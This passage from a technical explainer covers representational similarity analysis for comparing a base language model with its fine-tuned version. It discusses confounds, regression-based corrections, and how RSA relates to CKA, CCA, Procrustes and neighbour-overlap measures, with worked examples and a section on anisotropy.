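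*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) finds that, in each of the six models it examines, the first token's massive activations begin at the same layer whatever the prompt. A layer profile based on averaged token vectors could therefore show a long stretch of high similarity in the middle layers that comes almost entirely from one token. Leaving out the first token removes most of this effect, but some may remain because punctuation marks and words such as "the" and "of" can also have massive activations.

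Studies that compare models with human judgements of words usually need one vector per concept. Researchers can average a word's activations over several sentences, which reduces the influence of each sentence but also merges the word's senses. For example, an average for "bank" over sentences about rivers and sentences about savings lies between the two senses and may resemble neither. Every concept also needs the same number of sentences, for the same reason that texts need similar lengths.

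Developers train chat models on text in a chat template, a fixed format whose markers separate the user's words from the model's reply. If a researcher gives the fine-tuned model text in the template and the base model the bare text, the similarity score mixes the effect of training with that of the template. The last token is then a template marker in the fine-tuned model and a word or full stop in the base model.

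Using the same format for both models removes the mismatch, but the base model may never have seen the chat template, and the chat model rarely sees text without it. It is better to run both models with and without the template. Comparing the two models on the same format then shows the effect of training, and comparing each model's results across formats shows the effect of the template.

### Agreement on an easy property

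Even with well-chosen vectors, two models can agree merely because the stimuli differ in some obvious way. Suppose a researcher wants to know what fine-tuning on sentiment did to a layer, and chooses 50 film reviews, half of them favourable, and 50 clauses from legal contracts. Suppose also that the distance between two texts is a sum of three parts:

- A difference in topic adds 10 in both models.
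- A difference in sentiment adds 2 in the fine-tuned model and nothing in the base model. (The legal clauses have no sentiment.)
- The wording adds an amount that varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 1, and fine-tuning has scrambled these amounts, so they are unrelated in the two models.

The Pearson score is 0.95 for this set and about 0 for a set of 100 film reviews that differ only in sentiment and such details of wording.

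Both scores are correct. About half the pairs in the first set combine a review with a legal clause, and both models put those pairs far apart. The 0.95 shows that the fine-tuned model still separates reviews from contracts, as expected, but it hides a complete change in how the model arranges the reviews. The researcher could also have detected this change in the mixed set by correlating only the distances between texts on the same topic.

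A confound is a property, other than the one under study, that affects the distances in both models. This concern predates the use of RSA on language models. Laakso and Cottrell had tried to answer an objection by Fodor and Lepore, who replied in 1999 that identical geometries can have different meanings. *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* gives their example of two people who represent a dog by the same pair of values, small and medium. The values stand for size and speed for one person, but usefulness and furriness for the other.

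In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) built networks with this problem. They fine-tuned one copy of VGG-16, an image classifier, on ordinary photographs in ten categories. They fine-tuned other copies on the same photographs after adding to each a single pixel whose position indicated the category. These other copies classified the altered photographs perfectly but did little better than chance on the originals, so they had learned to rely on the pixel and ignore the rest of the image.

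In one version, the researchers arranged the ten pixel positions so that categories far apart in the ordinary network also had pixels far apart. On photographs with the pixel, the similarity score between the two networks was then about as high as the score between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower when the pixel positions were unrelated to the ordinary network's distances, and it was low in every version when the photographs had no pixel. All the networks started from the same pretrained weights, so the experiment compares fine-tuned versions of one base model.

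Dujmović and colleagues repeated the experiment with recordings from macaque visual cortex, replacing the pixel with a small patch. A network that relied on the patch matched the recordings as well as a network trained on natural images did.

These results depended on fitting the pixel positions to a known set of distances, which is unlikely to happen by chance. In another experiment, the researchers instead placed the pixels by hand according to an ordinary hierarchy of categories, with living things at one end of the image and inanimate objects at the other. The network again matched human brain scans as well as one trained on natural images did. Text has similar hierarchies. Legal clauses differ from film reviews in vocabulary, sentence length and punctuation as well as in topic, so two models could produce similar distances while relying on different properties.

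Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not show whether such confounds explain any published result. They recommend testing on more varied stimuli and running experiments that manipulate the suspected property directly.

### Removing a confound after the fact

If the stimuli are already fixed, a researcher can try to subtract the confound. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) treats the similarity of the inputs as the confound. Images with similar pixels produce similar activations in the first layer of almost any network, even a random one. Cui, Kumar and colleagues made two random networks by adding heavy noise to all the weights of ResNet-18, another image classifier. The first layers of these two networks had a similarity of 0.99 under CKA, the measure related to RSA, compared with only 0.95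 for the original network and a properly fine-tuned version of it.

Their remedy is to regress out the input distances. If $d_k$ is the distance between pair *k* at some layer and $d_k^0$ the distance between the same pair in the input, the corrected distance is

$$\tilde d_k = d_k - \hat\alpha \, d_k^0, \qquad \hat\alpha = \frac{\sum_k d_k \, d_k^0}{\sum_k (d_k^0)^2}$$

The researcher corrects the distances for both models in this way and then correlates them as usual. The same correction lowered the CKA similarity to 0.43 for the random networks and 0.72 for the fine-tuned pair, which one would expect to be more similar.

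Cui and colleagues also tested the correction on RSA itself. They trained 50 networks on small photographs and checked how many were more similar to a network trained on a larger collection than random networks are to one another. When the baseline was networks randomised by noise, ordinary RSA detected this greater similarity for 18% of the trained networks in the first block of layers and none in the second, while corrected RSA detected it for all of them in both blocks. Neither version detected it for any network from the third block on. One likely reason is that deeper layers transform the input too much for a simple subtraction to capture its influence.

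The formula also has no constant term, so when it is applied to distances, the corrected distances can still correlate with the input distances. For example, if the input distances were 1, 2 and 3 and a layer's distances were 11, 12 and 13, the corrected distances would correlate with the input distances at −1. This is mostly not a problem for CKA because it can use centred matrices, whose entries average zero. For RSA, adding a constant to the regression fixes this.

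For text, Cui and colleagues used XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT. They fine-tuned it to rate the similarity of sentences in English, Spanish, Polish or Russian, and expected it to change more for languages less like English. The rank correlation with this expected order was −0.36 for ordinary CKA and 0.92 for corrected CKA. This supports the correction less than it seems to, because XLM-RoBERTa had already learned all four languages in pretraining, so it is not obvious that fine-tuning on Russian should change it more than fine-tuning on English. The test also did not include RSA.

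In a language model, the embedding-layer distances are the obvious candidate for the input distances. Subtracting them would remove agreement that comes from vocabulary, which accounts for much of the gap between reviews and contracts. It would not remove a confound that appears only after the model has combined the words, and it would also discount word-level distinctions that fine-tuning preserved.

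Regression can also target a named property instead of the whole input. In *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025) asked 40 German speakers to pick the odd one out from sets of three nouns. The 40 nouns allow 9,880 such sets, and the choices gave a similarity for every pair of nouns. They compared these similarities with the cosine distances between the nouns' vectors in five models. For BERT and GPT-2 they used the input embeddings, so the results do not cover the layers above. The Spearman scores ranged from 0.14 for GPT-2 to 0.53 for word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector.

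They then removed from each vector whatever a linear regression could predict from the word's concreteness, meaning how much it refers to something people can perceive. Agreement with the human judgements fell by 20.6% on average. Doing the same for word frequency, word length or similarity of spelling changed agreement by less than 7.6%.

Iaia and colleagues conclude that concreteness drives the agreement between people and models. Concreteness clearly contributes, but about four fifths of the agreement remained after it was removed. The choice of stimuli also favoured this result, because a property that barely varies among the stimuli cannot contribute much to the distances. The researchers took their nouns from the group with the widest range of concreteness and deliberately included eight very concrete and eight very abstract ones, but kept word length within a narrow range.

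In the paper's appendix, removing imageability (how easily a word calls up a mental image) had a smaller effect than removing concreteness, even though the two correlate at 0.93 for these 40 nouns. Properties that overlap this closely should give similar results if the regression removes what they share, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

### Designs that vary one thing

A comparison is usually safer when only one factor can change. Abnar and colleagues did this by comparing each model with itself under different amounts of preceding text, a method they call representational stability analysis. At the lowest setting, the model received only the target words. The next setting added the earlier part of the same sentence, and further settings added whole earlier sentences. The target words stayed the same, so their meanings in isolation could not account for any change in the score.

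In the two recurrent models, the first layer's arrangement stopped changing once the context was longer than about three sentences. In BERT, each additional sentence kept changing the arrangement, and the first layer was more sensitive than the last. Abnar and colleagues attribute BERT's sensitivity to attention, which connects every position directly to every other. Position may also contribute, because extra text in front of a word moves it to a later position, and BERT adds its position vectors at the input, where they would affect the first layer most.

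Like the scores between BERT's layers, these scores help show how large the effect of fine-tuning is. If adding one earlier sentence lowers the base model's score with itself to 0.8, and fine-tuning lowers the score to 0.9 on the same stimuli, then fine-tuning has changed the similarities among the stimuli less than adding one sentence of context does. Comparing a chat model's representations with and without its chat template is also a stability analysis.

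Another approach is to build a dissimilarity matrix from a hypothesis and check how well a model's distances match it. Lepori and McCoy (2020), in *Picking BERT's Brain*, tested whether BERT's activation for a verb reflects the verb's subject more than other nearby nouns. They generated sentences such as "The doctors by the cars are ugly" and took the final activation of "is" or "are". The two nouns in each sentence were either both singular or both plural, and any noun could fill either place, so neither number nor meaning indicated which was the subject. The other noun was also closer to the verb than the subject was.

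They then built three sets of comparison vectors from GloVe, a method that, like word2vec, gives each word one fixed vector. Each comparison vector joined the verb's GloVe vector to that of the subject, of the other noun, or of a random noun that did not occur in the sentence. Including the verb in all three meant that the difference between "is" and "are" could not favour any of them. Lepori and McCoy computed the scores on 100 samples of 200 sentences each, with these averages:

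| Sentences | Subject | Other noun | Random noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a prepositional phrase | 0.524 | 0.478 | 0.440 |
| With a relative clause | 0.667 | 0.651 | 0.600 |

In the first row, a random noun that is not in the sentence scores 0.440, so the subject's score of 0.524 is not strong evidence on its own that the verb's activation reflects its subject. The relevant figures are the differences from the random noun's score, which are 0.084 for the subject and 0.038 for the other noun. These differences are small but consistent across samples.

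A further experiment controlled for word order. In "The person believes that the politician loves himself", the pronoun refers to the second noun, but replacing it with "him" makes it refer to the first. BERT's activation for the pronoun matched the correct noun better than the other noun in both cases (0.717 against 0.696 for "himself"-type pronouns and 0.726 against 0.715 for "him"-type ones). A preference for one position therefore cannot explain the result.

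Lepori and McCoy also tested the classifier token as a summary of the whole sentence. In simple subject-verb-object sentences, its activations matched the verb at 0.301, the object at 0.185 and the subject at 0.113. Sentence comparisons that use this token are therefore likely to reflect some words much more than others.

Hypothesis matrices can also show what fine-tuning changed. In the example with 100 film reviews, the matrix could have 0 for pairs of reviews with the same sentiment and 1 for pairs with opposite sentiment. It would correlate at about 0 with the base model's distances and at 0.71 with the fine-tuned model's, which would show that sentiment is the property fine-tuning added.

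## How it differs from other measures of representational similarity

RSA is one of many ways to compare two layers. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for such measures, includes 24 of them. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) sort most measures into two families. Canonical correlation analysis and Procrustes distance fit a mapping from the units of one layer to those of the other. RSA and centred kernel alignment (CKA) compare how each layer arranges the stimuli, without fitting a mapping. Measures of neighbour overlap also work without a mapping, but they compare only which stimuli lie closest together in each layer.

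In the formulas below, *X* is the base representation and *Y* the fine-tuned one, each a matrix with a row for each of *n* stimuli and a column for each of *d* units. The first step is to centre each matrix by subtracting the layer's average activation across stimuli from every row, so that each column averages zero.

### Centred kernel alignment

Linear CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing neural networks, is

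$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top} X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top} X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\top} Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator looks like a comparison of units, because each entry of $Y^{\top} X$ combines one unit from each layer. But it is also a comparison of stimuli:

$$\lVert Y^{\top} X \rVert_F^2 = \sum_{i,j} (XX^{\top})_{ij} \, (YY^{\top})_{ij}$$

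The entry $(XX^{\top})_{ij}$ is the inner product of a layer's activations for stimuli *i* and *j*. The numerator of CKA multiplies the two layers' tables of inner products entry by entry and sums the results. The denominator is the product of the two tables' Frobenius norms, so CKA is the cosine similarity between the tables.

CKA is the same quantity that statisticians have called the RV coefficient since the 1970s. It generalises the squared Pearson correlation to many variables, so if each layer had a single unit, CKA would equal the squared correlation between the two units.

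CKA stays the same when a layer's activations are all rotated together, shifted by the same vector or multiplied by the same number, but it changes when they are stretched along a single direction. For the four stimuli in the earlier worked example, CKA is 0.96, while RSA with Pearson's correlation gave 0.90.

### What separates CKA from RSA

Write *K* for the table of inner products $XX^{\top}$. The squared Euclidean distance between two stimuli is then

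$$D_{ij} = K_{ii} + K_{jj} - 2K_{ij}$$

Double centring subtracts the row mean and column mean from each entry of a table, then adds back the mean of the whole table. In the table of squared distances, the term $K_{ii}$ is constant along row *i* and $K_{jj}$ is constant down column *j*, so double centring removes both. The rows and columns of *K* already average zero because the activations are centred, which leaves $-2K$. The factor −2 appears in both layers' tables and cancels in the cosine. Linear CKA is therefore the cosine between two double-centred tables of squared distances. Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, pointed out this link, which users of the two methods had mostly overlooked.

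Ordinary RSA does not double-centre the distances. Pearson's correlation subtracts only their overall mean, which can change the score substantially. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, describes a case with three stimuli in which CKA is 0 but the cosine between the uncentred distances is about 1/3. One arrangement that gives these scores places C halfway between A and B in the first layer, and places A and B together with C elsewhere in the second. The squared distances AB, AC and BC are 4, 1 and 1 in the first layer and 0, 1 and 1 in the second. Their Pearson correlation is −1, and the three scores differ only because of the centring.

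CKA also includes the diagonal, which RSA leaves out. Double centring replaces the zeros on the diagonal with values that reflect each stimulus's squared distance from the average activation. A stimulus that lies far from the average in both layers can therefore raise CKA considerably.

The directions in which activations vary most have the greatest influence on CKA. Let $u_i^X$ be the *i*-th principal component of *X*, scaled to length 1, with one value per stimulus, and let $\lambda_i^X$ be proportional to the variance along it. Kornblith and colleagues show that

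$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_i^X \lambda_j^Y \, (u_i^X \cdot u_j^Y)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\lambda_i^X)^2} \, \sqrt{\sum_j (\lambda_j^Y)^2}}$$

If two layers share two components, and one has ten times the variance of the other in both layers, the larger component adds a hundred times as much to the numerator of linear CKA. RSA with squared Euclidean distances weights components in much the same way, and unsquared distances or rank correlations reduce the imbalance without removing it.

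These differences may matter little when the data have a clear structure. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compared brain regions with vision and language models, then repeated the analysis with other measures. Across regions, the RSA and CKA results correlated at 0.91. CKA gave higher scores to one of the higher visual areas and lower scores to early visual cortex, which the paper attributes to CKA's sensitivity to dominant components. Switching from Pearson's to Spearman's correlation within RSA made almost no difference (a correlation of 0.99).

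### Canonical correlation

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the units in each layer such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across stimuli. It then looks for a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on. This gives a list of correlations $\rho_1 \geq \rho_2 \geq \dots$, and the usual score is the mean of these or of their squares. For two layers of *d* units, the mean square is

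$$R^2_{\text{CCA}} = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{i} \rho_i^2 = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{i,j} (u_i^X \cdot u_j^Y)^2$$

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) can be scored with the same sum as in the linear CKA formula, but without the variances, so a principal component with almost no variance counts as much as the largest one. The score also stays the same under any invertible linear map of either layer, including a rotation or a stretch, because the weights CCA fits to each layer's neurons can compensate for the map.

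CCA gives every component equal weight, which makes it sensitive to noise in the smallest ones. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) addresses this by first discarding the smallest components, usually keeping enough to account for 99% of the variance. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) points out that SVCCA loses full invariance as a result, because stretching a direction can change which components are kept.

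Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps all the correlations but gives more weight to those that account for more of one layer's activations. A layer compared with a linearly transformed copy of itself still scores 1, since every correlation is 1. If the layers also differ in other ways, the weights depend on the choice of axes, so even a rotation can change the score.

CCA needs many more stimuli than units. In the four-stimulus example, the centred activations of each two-unit layer span a plane in a three-dimensional space. Two such planes always share a line, so the first canonical correlation is 1 regardless of how fine-tuning changed the layer. The mean squared correlation is 0.97, and only the second correlation reflects that change.

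### Procrustes distance

Procrustes distance measures how far apart two layers remain after the best possible rotation or reflection:

$$P(X, Y) = \min_{R} \lVert X - YR \rVert_F$$

where *R* ranges over all rotations and reflections. Researchers often scale both matrices to length 1 first, which removes differences in overall size. The squared distance is then $2 - 2s$, with

$$s = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top} X \rVert_*}{\lVert X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y \rVert_F}$$

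Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how much the matrix stretches space in different directions. The value *s* is 1 when two layers differ only by a rotation and uniform scaling.

The numerator of CKA adds the squares of the same singular values, so a single large one affects CKA much more than it affects *s*. In the earlier example, where fine-tuning amplified one unit of a 768-unit layer tenfold, the RSA score was 0.30. Linear CKA also approaches 0.30 as the number of stimuli grows, but *s* is 0.95.

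In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) nevertheless describe Procrustes distance as the stricter measure. They prove that a small Procrustes distance guarantees a small average difference between the outputs of linear readouts from the two layers, but the reverse can fail. The amplified unit is consistent with this theorem, which concerns absolute differences between tables of inner products. CKA divides by the lengths of those tables, and the length is very small for a layer with 768 equally important directions.

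### Nearest-neighbour overlap

The simplest local measure takes the *k* nearest neighbours of each stimulus in both layers and calculates what share of them the layers have in common. If $N_k^X(i)$ is the set of neighbours of stimulus *i* in the base model, the score is

$$m_k(X, Y) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k^X(i) \cap N_k^Y(i)|}{k}$$

Many papers call this mutual *k*-nearest neighbours. A related measure in *ReSi*, the Jaccard similarity, divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of stimuli that are neighbours in either layer. Both depend only on which stimuli are neighbours, so changing the distances has no effect if the neighbour sets stay the same.

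Centred kernel nearest-neighbour alignment (CKNNA) lies between neighbour overlap and CKA. Minyoung Huh and colleagues introduced it in 2024 in their work on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that networks trained on different kinds of data develop increasingly similar representations. With *L* for $YY^{\top}$, the score is

$$\text{CKNNA}(X, Y) = \frac{\sum_{(i,j) \in A \cap B} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{(i,j) \in A} K_{ij}^2} \, \sqrt{\sum_{(i,j) \in B} L_{ij}^2}}$$

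where *A* contains the pairs in which *j* is among the *k* nearest neighbours of *i* in the base model, and *B* the corresponding pairs in the fine-tuned model. If *k* is large enough to include all other stimuli, this becomes CKA without the diagonal. With a small *k* it covers only close pairs, but it measures their inner products from the average of all stimuli, so the score is not purely local.

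### Three fine-tuned layers

A small example shows how these measures differ. Suppose a base layer has two units and eight stimuli. The first coordinate is −4, −2, 2 or 4, and for each of these values there is one stimulus with a second coordinate of 0.5 and one with −0.5. The stimuli form two clusters of four, one on the left and one on the right. Fine-tuning could change this layer in three ways:

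- It rotates all the activations together.
- It multiplies the second coordinate by ten.
- It moves the clusters apart without changing their shape, so that the first coordinate becomes −10, −8, 8 or 10.

The table compares each result with the base layer. RSA uses squared Euclidean distances and Pearson's correlation, and the two neighbour measures use *k* = 3. The CCA value is the mean squared correlation, and the Procrustes value is the similarity *s*.

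| Measure | Rotated | One direction scaled tenfold | Clusters moved apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 1 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| CCA | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Procrustes | 1 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| Neighbour overlap | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| CKNNA | 1 | 0.42 | 0.96 |

Rotation changes none of the scores. The scaling lowers every score except CCA. Neighbour overlap falls because each stimulus used to be closest to the one directly above or below it, which is now ten units away.

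SVCCA's result for the scaled layer depends on the variance threshold. The first coordinate accounts for 98% of the variance in the base model, and the second for 71% in the fine-tuned one. With the usual threshold of 99%, SVCCA keeps both coordinates in both models and gives a similarity of 1. With a threshold of 70%, it keeps only the first coordinate in the base model and only the second in the fine-tuned one, and gives 0.

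The scores also depend on which direction fine-tuning amplifies. Multiplying the first coordinate by ten instead would leave every score in the table at 0.99 or higher, because that coordinate already determined most of the distances and these measures are unaffected by overall size. A high score therefore does not rule out a large change along a direction that was already dominant.

Moving the clusters apart triples the distance between their centres, from 6 to 18, but no score falls below 0.92. The neighbour overlap stays at exactly 1 because each stimulus's three nearest neighbours are still in its own cluster. CKNNA falls slightly, even though the neighbours are the same, because the clusters are now further from the overall average. CCA drops slightly because the first coordinate varies within clusters as well as between them. If the clusters differed in one coordinate and their members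 only in another, moving the clusters apart would be a linear stretch, and CCA would be 1.

### Which changes should count

Researchers have long disagreed about how a measure should treat cases like the scaled layer. Maithra Raghu and colleagues, who proposed SVCCA in 2017, argued that a measure should be invariant to any invertible linear map, because the next layer's weights can compensate for such a map just as they can for a single amplified feature. If training changes the activations *X* to *XA* and the next weight matrix *W* to $A^{-1}W$, the product is still *XW*. On this view, the tenfold stretch is only a different way of storing the same information.

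However, Kornblith and colleagues object that measures like CCA cannot tell full-rank representations apart when there are too few stimuli. CCA would therefore have been useless for Gauthier and Levy's study, which used fewer sentences than BERT has units.

Their second objection, which would hold even with unlimited stimuli, is that stretching a direction affects what a network learns next, even if the next layer could undo the stretch. This happens because gradient descent learns fastest along the directions with the most variance. Networks trained from different random starts also tend to agree on their largest components, which suggests that scale isn't just an accident of training.

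Kornblith and colleagues tested whether each measure could match corresponding layers in separately trained copies of a network. In small image networks, linear CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time and mean squared CCA only 10.6%. But in transformer encoders trained to translate English into German, all the measures did reasonably well. For activations taken after the residual connection, CCA was right 95.2% of the time and linear CKA 73.6%. The transformer test used 75,804 tokens, which gave CCA plenty of stimuli. CKA's advantage in image networks is therefore a poor reason to prefer it for a language model's residual stream.

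In a transformer's residual stream, stretching one direction increases the size by which RMSNorm divides each activation vector. The increase differs from token to token, so no fixed change to the next weight matrix can correct for it. The argument for ignoring all linear maps is therefore only approximate there, although the argument for ignoring rotations is exact. Inside an attention head, however, the model multiplies the value vectors directly by an output matrix, which can undo any invertible linear map.

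Harvey and colleagues show that linear CKA and mean squared CCA both measure how well the best linear readouts from two layers agree, averaged over random targets. Each readout predicts a target, with one value per stimulus, from a layer's activations, and the best readout balances accuracy against a penalty. The two measures differ in the penalty, which is on large weights for linear CKA and on large outputs for mean squared CCA.

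In the scaled layer, a readout of the second coordinate can use weights a tenth as large. This changes CKA, which depends on how large the readout weights must be, but not CCA, which depends only on what information is available. The targets in this argument are random and unrelated from one stimulus to the next, unlike those of any real task, so neither average measures how well two layers agree on a particular task.

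Distances determine the activations up to a shift and a rotation or reflection, so they retain everything that affects a readout with a penalty on large weights. *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries* makes a similar case for RSA, arguing that the full distance matrix captures the information available to any linear decoder. But a single correlation between two such matrices loses some of that information.

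Other researchers reject both positions. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) argues that even invariance to rotation may be too generous. Shuffling the pixels of an image is a rotation (or reflection) in pixel space and does not affect CKA, but it destroys the image's spatial structure. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) ignores geometry and defines two representations as similar if they contain exactly the same information about the input. This definition is too coarse for locating the effects of fine-tuning, because if every stimulus has a distinct activation in both models, both contain enough information to identify it, however much training has rearranged the activations.

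In a study of fine-tuning, reporting both RSA and CCA is more informative than reporting either alone. If the RSA score falls while the CCA score stays near 1, and there are many more stimuli than units, fine-tuning has mostly rescaled or mixed existing directions. If both scores fall, a linear map cannot account for the change.

### Changes that do not affect the output

As in deep linear networks, RSA scores for nonlinear networks can vary while the function stays the same. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, study networks with one hidden layer and find three basic ways to change the hidden activations without changing the output. These are adding a neuron whose effect on the output is zero or cancels out, duplicating a neuron and splitting its output weight between the copies, and scaling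 a neuron's activation and adjusting its output weight to match. Each neuron contributes its own term to the table of inner products, so duplicating a neuron doubles its term. With enough spare neurons, two networks that compute the same function can have almost uncorrelated tables. Under certain conditions, choosing the version with the smallest weights removes this ambiguity, and each feature's influence on the geometry then reflects its contribution to the output.

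*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives an example without any spare neurons. Four neurons respond to directions on a circle, with preferred directions spaced 90 degrees apart. Rotating all four preferences by the same angle does not affect how well a linear readout can recover the direction. But for stimuli at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, it changes the inner product between neighbouring stimuli from 0 to as much as 0.5. At that maximum, the linear CKA with the original arrangement is 0.82. The argument requires a task that treats all directions alike, and ordinary text has few symmetries this neat.

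Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, apply the same concern to comparisons between networks and brains. Under their main theorems, a sufficiently hard task leaves little room for different solutions. If two networks have no redundant neurons and their activations match up to a linear map in adjacent layers, their individual neurons must also match, apart from order and scale. This result does not carry over directly to RSA and CKA, because duplicating or rescaling neurons can change both scores without affecting how the network performs the task. They therefore divide the table of inner products into a core that the task determines and a remainder that it does not. The core obeys their theorems, but the remainder can dominate the raw score unless it is removed.

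Yamins and Nayebi predict that among networks that perform well, linear regression from one network to another will track behaviour better than raw RSA or CKA. An earlier comparison by Yiqing Bo and colleagues found the opposite. Yamins and Nayebi attribute that result to the many untrained networks in the sample, but this explanation still needs a direct test.

Duplicate neurons are less of a problem for most layer profiles of language models, which compare the residual stream. If two copies of a feed-forward neuron each contribute half of the original neuron's output, the residual stream stays the same. Duplicates are a greater risk for studies that compare the hidden neurons inside feed-forward blocks. In the residual stream, the nearest equivalent is a direction that later layers barely use. Because the loss hardly depends on such a direction, fine-tuning does little to change it directly,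 but it can change it as a side effect of updating weights that also have other uses. The RSA score would then fall with almost no change in the model's output.

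## Anisotropy and dominant dimensions

A direction that later layers barely use can lower an RSA score without affecting a model's output. Conversely, two models can score highly because they share one large direction, even if they arrange the stimuli differently in every other respect. Researchers usually discuss these problems as anisotropy, a term that covers two different things. One is an offset shared by all activations, which distorts RSA scores little. The other is a direction along which activations vary far more than along any other, which can determine almost the whole score.

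### What anisotropy measures

Kawin Ethayarajh (2019) studied the activations of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, and defined a layer's anisotropy as the average cosine similarity between the activations of randomly chosen tokens. This average would be close to 0 if activations pointed equally in all directions. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) summarises the result that the activations of almost any two words in GPT-2's final layer point in nearly the same direction.

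Later models are similarly anisotropic. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) reports averages between 0.74 and 0.98 across all layers of three models trained on code. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports 0.9999 for the internal states of Mamba-130M, a small non-transformer language model.

A short formula shows what these averages measure. If $\hat{x}$ is an activation scaled to length 1, the average cosine over random pairs is

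$$\overline{\cos} = \lVert \text{mean}(\hat{x}) \rVert^2$$

The average cosine between activations is the squared length of their average direction, so it measures only their shared offset from the origin. If activations varied widely along one axis but equally often in both directions, their average would be zero and the layer would count as isotropic. Timkey and van Schijndel make the same distinction. A dimension with a large constant value pushes all cosines towards 1 without changing which pairs are more similar than others, whereas a dimension with an average near zero and a large variance keeps the average cosine low but determines which pairs are similar.

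### A common offset

The worked example had four stimuli with activations of length 1, before and after fine-tuning. Suppose every activation gains a third coordinate with the value 7, so that B in the base model becomes (0.8, 0.6, 7). Each vector now has a squared length of 50, and the cosine distance between two stimuli is

$$1 - \frac{u \cdot v + 49}{50} = \frac{1 - u \cdot v}{50}$$

where *u* and *v* are the original vectors. Every distance has shrunk fiftyfold. The average cosine similarity in the base model is now 0.985, which is extreme anisotropy by the usual measure. Yet the RSA score between the two models is still 0.90, because dividing a list by 50 does not change its correlation with another list.

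The result is exact because all the activations have the same length and the offset is at right angles to the differences between them. For an offset *m* much longer than the original activations, the general rule is approximately

$$d_{\cos}(u + m, v + m) \approx \frac{\lVert P(u - v) \rVert^2}{2 \lVert m \rVert^2}$$

where *P* removes the part of a vector that lies along *m*. A large offset thus turns cosine distance into something close to squared Euclidean distance, which depends on length. Tripling the length of A in the base model leaves all the original cosine distances unchanged, so the score between the original and altered layers is 1. If both layers have the extra coordinate of 7, the score is 0.79.

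The offset also hides differences along its own direction, as the earlier shift of (5, 0) did.

Centring the activations removes the offset, a correction that Euclidean distance doesn't need. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) cites a 2021 argument by Daniel Biś and colleagues that much of the apparent anisotropy in language models is such an offset, and that the activations are closer to isotropic without it.

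Rounding can also erase small differences between vectors. *Lost in State Space* points out that the angle between two vectors is about ten times smaller at a cosine of 0.9999 than at 0.99. In 16-bit arithmetic, the numbers just below 1 are about 0.0005 apart, so a cosine of 0.9999 rounds to exactly 1 and the distance becomes zero. Centring the activations or computing the cosines in 32-bit arithmetic avoids this loss.

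### A shared coordinate that varies

The second kind of anisotropy is more serious. Suppose one model has the base activations from the worked example, A (1, 0), B (0.8, 0.6), C (0, 1) and D (−0.6, 0.8). Another model arranges the same stimuli in an unrelated way, as A (1, 0), B (−0.6, 0.8), C (0.8, 0.6) and D (0, 1). With squared Euclidean distances, the Pearson score between the two models is −0.27.

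Now give both models an extra coordinate with the value 5 for A and C and 0 for B and D. The squared distances are:

| Pair | First model, before | Second model, before | First model, after | Second model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 0.4 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 28.2 |
| AC | 2 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.4 |
| AD | 3.2 | 2 | 28.2 | 27 |
| BC | 0.8 | 2 | 25.8 | 27 |
| BD | 2 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.4 |
| CD | 0.4 | 0.8 | 25.4 | 25.8 |

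The score rises to 0.995, although the models still disagree in their other two coordinates. Spearman's correlation reduces the distortion but still rises from −0.36 to 0.73.

A fine-tuned model is likely to inherit any dominant dimensions its base model has, whereas two models trained from different random starts would not be expected to share them. The RSA score between the base and fine-tuned models can therefore stay close to 1 even if fine-tuning has rearranged the stimuli along most other directions.

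Timkey and van Schijndel found single dimensions with this much influence in real models. They took 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia and split each cosine similarity into the contributions of the 768 dimensions. In two layers of XLNet, one dimension contributed more than 99% of the average cosine. In the final layer, that dimension's mean value was 180, while the other dimensions averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

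They then deleted the dimensions that contributed most and correlated the resulting cosines with the original ones. This correlation is in effect an RSA score between a layer and a copy that lacks a few dimensions. The table gives the squared correlation, the share of the variance in the original cosines that the remaining dimensions explain.

| Layer | One dimension removed | Three removed |
|---|---|---|
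| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.046 | 0.048 |
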